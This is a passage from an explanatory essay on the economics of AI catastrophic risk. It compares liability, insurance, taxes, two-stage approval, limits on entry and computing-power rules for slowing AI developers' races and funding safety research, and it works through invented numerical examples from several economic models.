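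The developer in the earlier example is worth $1 trillion and refuses to spend $20 billion to remove a 1% chance of $10 trillion in harm, because its owners expect to lose only $10 billion. Suppose the same fault also has a 20% chance of causing an accident that does $1 billion of harm. Ordinary damages for that accident would add only $0.2 billion to the owners' expected loss. Punitive damages of $450 billion would add about $90 billion, and the developer would then pay for the precaution.

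Now suppose the developer could prevent the smaller accident alone for $1 billion. It would do that and avoid the punitive damages, leaving the risk of catastrophe unchanged. As with the coal tax and the soot filter, one charge works for two harms only if the company has no cheap way to reduce one without the other. Weil acknowledged in a reply to critics that companies might eliminate "warning shots" without doing much about catastrophes. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk.

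A court would have to judge which precautions pass this test and, to set the damages, estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe that had not happened. Liability only postpones the argument about the size of the risk until after an accident, when people may know more.

Weil himself does not think liability can correct every failure. In a blog post for LawAI, he wrote that liability alone "is not an effective tool for solving public good problems", and gave safety research as an example. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes still earns nothing when its safety findings protect another company's customers. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggested paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. This would help support safety research, but the fund would be a second instrument, and its income would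 depend on accidents and court cases rather than on how much research was worth doing.

Liability for the hazard alone would not end the contest either. If each developer in Gan's model has to account for all the hazard its research creates for the three companies, the chance of catastrophe is still 33%, compared with 6% under the common rule. Making developers also account for the harm to people outside the companies would slow them further. Liability could in principle offset the contest, because both affect how fast developers move, but only if damages were high enough and developers could pay them.

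### Could insurers do both jobs?

Compulsory insurance is another way to make developers pay before a catastrophe. Weil would require it. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a summary of one of his talks, says the required cover would grow with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer with a riskier system would pay a higher premium now, even if it expected a disaster to bankrupt it.

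Insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else pays for the harm, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect policyholders, charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover them. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophes that hurt people other than customers. For everyday product accidents, the market already gives companies some reason to be careful, as in Tsoy's model.

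Insurers might also correct the spillovers from safety research. Suppose a safety study costs €30 million and would reduce the expected damages of each of three developers by €15 million. No developer would pay for it alone. An insurer that covers all three would save €45 million in expected claims, so it would pay for the study and share the results with all three. The insurer might also judge the risk less optimistically than a company's founders. A single requirement to buy insurance could therefore affect development speed, safety effort and the sharing of safety findings.

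This works best if one insurer covers all the major developers. If three insurers covered one developer each, none of them would save enough to pay for the study. Competing insurers might also charge too little to win customers, as some have done in other industries. Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal requirement that would lead to a single specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, which he doubts would appear without a law. Ideally it would be a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer, since the risk would then stay with the company.

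The premium reflects only the losses the insurer has to pay. Suppose the policy in the earlier example pays at most $50 billion. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected payment is $0.5 billion, while the expected harm to society is $100 billion. The premium gives the developer some reason to be careful, but far too little. A private insurer could hardly promise to pay $10 trillion, so raising the policy's limit would close only part of the gap.

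An insurer that covered every developer would save money if they all slowed down together, so it could instead refuse to cover any developer that put too much computing power into capability research. In effect, this would enforce a version of Gan's common rule. The insurer would need to check what its customers' computers were doing, and it would have little reason to consider any harm beyond the limit of its policies.

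## What suggests that AI risk needs several instruments?

A speed limit that binds every developer could correct several failures at once because they all distort the same decision. Economists who see a need for more instruments mostly study things that a speed limit does not control, such as how widely a developer tests a system before release, how novel its design is, or which company in a supply chain does the safety work. In some of their models, an instrument can help or do harm depending on what else the government does.

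### Taxing a developer whose beliefs are hidden

Guerreiro and colleagues study a developer that has already designed a system and expects less harm from it than the government does. At first, the developer can release the system to everyone or beta test it on a limited group. Releasing it to more people is more likely to reveal how harmful it is, but also causes more harm in the meantime. Later, the developer can release the system to everyone or withdraw it.

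One kind of Pigouvian tax charges the developer for harm after it happens, as legal liability does. This leads to the socially best amount of testing and release if the developer and the government agree about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, or nothing if it thinks its system is harmless, so the tax does not deter it.

The other kind charges in advance for the harm that the government expects. It can prevent a harmful final release, since the government can tax away all the revenue. But it does not produce the right amount of testing. An optimistic developer is confident that the test will reassure the government, so it overestimates the future profit from testing and tests the system on too many people.

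In an invented example, a test on a million people is certain to reveal the harm, and a smaller test succeeds with a probability equal to the square root of its share of that million. A test on 40,000 people has a 20% chance of success. Each test user causes €50 more harm than benefit on average. The government values a successful test at €20 million, because society could then release the system if it proved safe. The best test has 40,000 users, because the extra chance of success from each additional user is worth less than €50. The table shows how many users three developers would choose.

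| Value that the developer puts on a successful test | Tax equal to the expected harm | The same tax plus €25 a user | No tax, but a limit of 40,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20m (agrees with the government) | 40,000 | 17,800 | 40,000 |
| €30m | 90,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| €40m | 160,000 | 71,100 | 40,000 |

The €25 surcharge is right for the second developer, too high for the first and too low for the third. The government would need a different rate for each developer, but it cannot observe their beliefs. Asking them would not help, because pessimists would pay less tax, so every developer would have a reason to claim to be one. In Gans's model, a tax set in advance was enough. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute the difference to hidden beliefs.

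Their solution is two-stage approval. The government either allows immediate release or first caps the number of test users, then uses the test results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. Every developer in the model wants at least as many test users as the government does, so a cap set at the government's preferred number gives the right test size for all of them. The government needs its own estimates of the harm and of what a test would reveal, but it does not need to know the developer's estimates.

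Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a real example of using limited release to learn about risks. Anthropic made that choice itself, whereas in the paper's model the government decides.

Two-stage approval is the best policy as judged by the government's own beliefs, so if the government is the one that misjudges the risk, the policy enforces its mistake. It also relies on being able to undo a release. Otherwise, the government can only allow or forbid the release. And approval comes too late to prevent a catastrophe during training.

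### Is two-stage approval one instrument or two?

In this model, a test requirement and a release permit are both limits on the number of users, set at different times. One corrects the size of the test and the other corrects the final release, so the number of limits matches the number of decisions to correct. Guerreiro and colleagues also show that a tax could have the same effect if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong number of users. An ordinary tax fails because it charges the same amount for each user and lets the developer choose how many to have.

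Guerreiro and colleagues concluded instead in their 2023 version that approval alone is not enough. In that version, everyone agrees about the risk, but the developer also chooses how novel its system is. A more novel system is more useful and has less predictable effects. The government can block a harmful release, but the developer still ignores most of the harm from systems that pass, so it makes them too novel.

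Full liability corrects the developer's decisions about novelty, testing and release, so one instrument is enough for all three. Liability is not enough when the developer cannot pay for all the harm. In the 2023 model, a developer never pays more than its revenue from the system.

Suppose a new system would bring in €100 million and has a 10% chance of doing €3 billion of harm. The expected harm is €300 million, but the developer can pay no more than its €100 million revenue, so it expects to pay only €10 million and releases the system untested. If the government requires a test first, the developer learns whether the system would do the harm. If it would, the developer withdraws it, because releasing it would mean handing over all the revenue and still suffering its own share of the harm. If it wouldn't, the developer releases it and owes nothing. The limit on what the developer can pay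 no longer affects its decisions, including how novel to make the system.

Compulsory testing combined with limited liability is therefore close to the best policy, and testing is needed only because liability is limited. Testing does delay some systems that are familiar enough to release immediately, but the loss is small if testing takes little time compared with the system's useful life.

Neither version covers a developer that is both optimistic and free to choose its design. Two-stage approval would still let it make the system too novel, and liability would not fully correct this because the developer would expect to pay too little. The government might also need to limit novelty directly. The European Union's ban on some high-risk uses is roughly such a limit, and its AI law also provides for supervised testing. The United States relies more on liability, which Guerreiro and colleagues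 think works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree about the risk, and courts can make developers pay.

### Limiting entry and supporting those who remain

Competition policy is another possible instrument. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while investing in safety makes a disaster less likely but delays success. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

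In their model, a firm can also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Firms keep racing above that level, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda explaining that they do so because a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part.

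Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that costs each of two firms €100 billion, and otherwise earns the winner €100 billion. If neither firm races, both get nothing. If only the rival races, the firm that stays out expects to lose €60 billion. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only €40 billion, because it faces the same danger but gains a 20% chance of the prize. If each firm expects the other to race, both therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did.

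Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because developers can work on safety as well as speed, but it makes AGI more dangerous when the number is above it. A cap on computing power might therefore reduce the risk of disaster in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one. Jensen and colleagues also found that more expensive computing power could make AI safer or more dangerous, but in their model the effect depended on the technology.

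Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue safety as well as capability. Support given before the number of firms falls could make matters worse. Limiting entry reduces the risk even without support, so this is an argument that two instruments would work better than one, not proof that one fails. Limiting entry also has a drawback, since customers usually benefit from competition.

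The same model gives some support to other single measures. If one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect. But such measures may still leave much of the risk in place, since in Gan's racing model rivals slow down when one developer does, but not nearly enough.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that rivalry can also make firms release systems too early or too late. A firm may rush to gain the advantage of being first, especially if the firms' technologies are similar. It may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk itself. A rule that delayed every release would correct the first problem but worsen the second. One instrument could still handle both if the government could tell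 which problem it faced and change the rule accordingly.

### Can faster safety research end the race?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, show why speeding up safety research and leaving developers alone may not be enough if the danger comes from capability running ahead of safety. In their model, two firms can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum, and can change speed at any time. Safety improves at a fixed speed below that maximum. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Until a disaster happens, a firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

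The firms may race at full speed, or they may *pace* themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only pacing is when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with an example in which safety improves at half the firms' maximum speed. By their formulas, two firms that start level with safety would each earn 0.40 by pacing and 0.345 by racing, relative to their initial rate of profit. But a firm cannot get the higher payoff by slowing down alone. A firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 if it slows while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races too. It would slow down only if it expected its rival to hold back after catching up.

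When safety improves faster, firms that keep level with it give up less growth, so pacing is possible in more cases and racing in fewer. But racing also becomes safer, because capability pulls ahead of safety more slowly, so racing may continue no matter how fast safety improves.

Suppose the hazard rises linearly with the distance by which capability leads safety. With the profits and discount rate from the same example, racing and pacing are both equilibria if each unit of distance adds 6.4 to the hazard and safety improves at half the firms' maximum speed. If safety improves at 90% of that speed, racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if each unit adds only 3, racing remains an equilibrium even as safety's speed approaches the firms' maximum.

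In the middle case, firms might need transparency as well as faster safety research. Suppose each firm sees its rival's new systems only at deployment, some time after they are finished. A firm can then secretly speed up and build a lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is sustainable only if this lag is short enough. If safety improves at half the maximum speed, their formula for a constant hazard implies that raising the hazard from 0.75 to 0.9 more than doubles the longest lag that still allows pacing.

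This is a good argument against relying on safety research alone. It is weaker evidence against a speed limit, because Fudenberg and Koh study when firms will hold back without government intervention. A limit that bound both firms would make them hold back regardless of what each expected the other to do. The model also takes the speed of safety progress as given, so it does not show how much extra funding would speed it up.

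*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a similar race and finds that different instruments act on different parts of it. Private liability makes unsafe release more expensive. Sharing the prize reduces the gain from releasing first. When firms check one another's research, the race slows during development, but the final stage, when one firm may try to break away, becomes less stable. This transparency may therefore need support from another instrument in the final stage, when the stakes are highest.

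### A safety rule for one firm can weaken another's effort

Many AI products pass through at least two companies. One develops a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask what happens when the government sets a minimum level of safety for one company or both.

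In their simplest example, the developer first brings the model to some level of safety, and the adapter can then raise it further. The product's revenue equals its final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two share the revenue equally, their formulas give these results:

| Minimum level of safety | Safety from the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
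|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the adapter | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the product's final safety level is 0.5. Requiring the adapter to reach at least 0.49 lowers the final level to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded that minimum. The developer knows that the adapter will have to reach 0.49 whatever level it starts from, so the developer stops doing any safety work. The adapter then does all of it, makes almost no profit, and stops at the legal minimum.

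Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this form, some weak minimum for the adapter always backfires if both companies receive part of the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this way. A strict rule for the adapter alone can therefore make the product as safe as two rules do, as the third row shows. Two rules achieve the same safety at lower cost because the companies divide the work equally, and both earn more than they did without regulation. Each company would have liked to promise the other more safety work, but neither could rely on such a promise without legal enforcement.

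The case for two instruments therefore rests partly on cost and who pays it. The example also assumes that safer products earn more money, which is doubtful for safety against catastrophes. If the developer gained nothing from safety, it would do no safety work without a rule, so a weak minimum for the adapter could not reduce the developer's effort.

### Two kinds of research, one stock of computing power

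Separate instruments for speed and safety are useful only if the government can change speed or safety without changing the other in a fixed proportion. Gan's paper on computing power examines this in a model where a regulator decides how one developer divides its computers among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, as in the racing model.

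The regulator can take computing power for safety research from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers gives them less service but doesn't delay capability advances, while taking it from capability research slows progress. Moving one percentage point of computing power from customers to safety research changes safety's share by +1 and capability's by 0, while moving it from capability research changes them by +1 and −1. The two transfers are therefore independent instruments, although both use the same computers.

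The two moves harm customers by different amounts. Delaying the end of the takeoff makes customers wait longer both for better models and for the computers that capability research will free up when it finishes. Gan finds that the less harmful source of extra computing power depends on what share of the developer's computing power customers will get at that point. Taking the extra power from customers harms them less if that share is above 63.5%, but capability research should contribute too if the share is lower.

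If all the computers freed from capability research could serve customers, customers' share would rise from 45% to 95% and customers would be the cheaper source. If none could, the share would stay at 45% and capability research should help to pay. Gan cites Anthropic's prospectus for both possibilities. Anthropic describes its computing power as a single pool that it can move between uses, but also warns that it may end up with equipment poorly suited to its needs.

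The threshold also depends on other assumptions. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff. If the limit is 34.5%, taking computing power from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, whatever happens afterwards, because each further cut in service hurts customers more than the last. A developer that already devotes more than about 64% of its computers to research should also take from research first. One developer's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its spending on computing power going to uses other than serving paying customers.

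In the main case, taking computing power only from customers and using more of it for safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. Under the rules Gan tested, also letting the regulator cut capability research improves either result by less than one percentage point. So the two instruments are independent, but the second adds little under this limit on lost service. These figures depend on the same assumed risks as the racing model, and the paper considers a single developer, using a 12-month limit on delay to represent its rivals.

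The problem is harder when safety work also advances capability. Suppose each percentage point of computing power spent on safety advances capability as much as half a point spent on capability research. A regulator that wants 10 more points of safety research without faster capability progress then has to take five from customers and five from capability research, rather than all 10 from customers, so it needs the second instrument.

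The instruments can overlap without being collinear. If a point of safety research adds as much to progress as σ points of capability research, and a point of capability research adds as much to safety as τ points of safety research, the rank is still two unless στ equals 1. But the instruments become nearly collinear as στ approaches 1. If σ and τ are both 0.9, a developer that wants the safety benefit of 10 more points of safety research without faster progress would have to raise the safety share by 53 points and cut the capability share by 47. Capability research would then have 3% of the developer's computers, and the rest of the increase in safety research would come out of the customers' share.

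Nobody has measured σ or τ, and regulators may struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart. Trout says that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in product quality. Gan cites evidence that cloud companies, which rent out computers, can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but considers it harder to distinguish safety research from capability research. A regulator that can observe only the total for research can control how much customers get, but not how developers divide the rest. That leaves it with one instrument for two margins, even if the two kinds of research are quite different.

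### Proposals that combine instruments

Gan describes a package from the AI Futures Project that would set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. Because the shares add up to 100%, the two minimums also limit capability research. If customers must get at least 60% and safety research at least 20%, no more than 20% can go to capability research. The two rules can therefore limit the speed of AI development and support safety research without a separate cap.

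The package would also restrict the AI models that developers may use to help with their research. In Gan's equations, the speed of progress depends on both the computing power used for capability research and the strength of the model that assists it. A limit on the model would act on the same margin as a cap on capability research, but it might still be useful if developers could evade one of them. The package's other element, a ceiling on monthly risk, is a target in Tinbergen's sense because a government cannot set risk directly.

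Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies soon supported him. According to Gan, Amodei wants developers to spend the extra time on safety research. Slowing down gives researchers more time, but it does not by itself give them more computers or staff. A developer could slow its capability research and use the freed computers to serve more customers. To ensure that safety research benefits, a government would need a rule about how developers use those computers as well as a rule about speed.

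Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warning that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. This warning applies especially to limits on entry.

In a 2025 paper, the economist Charles Jones studies how much society should spend on reducing AI risk. Gan reports that Jones asks on the last page whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, should pay for safety research. As with the taxes Faivre and Cen discuss, the rate that slows developers by the right amount would not generally raise the right amount of money for the research.

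Suppose developers buy €100 billion of chips a year without a tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces their purchases by €1 billion. Taxes of 10% and 90% would each raise €9 billion, but the first would reduce purchases by a tenth and the second by nine tenths. To halve purchases, the government would need a 50% tax, which would raise €25 billion whether or not safety researchers could make good use of that much. It could set purchases and research funding separately only if it could use some of the revenue for other purposes or add money from other taxes.
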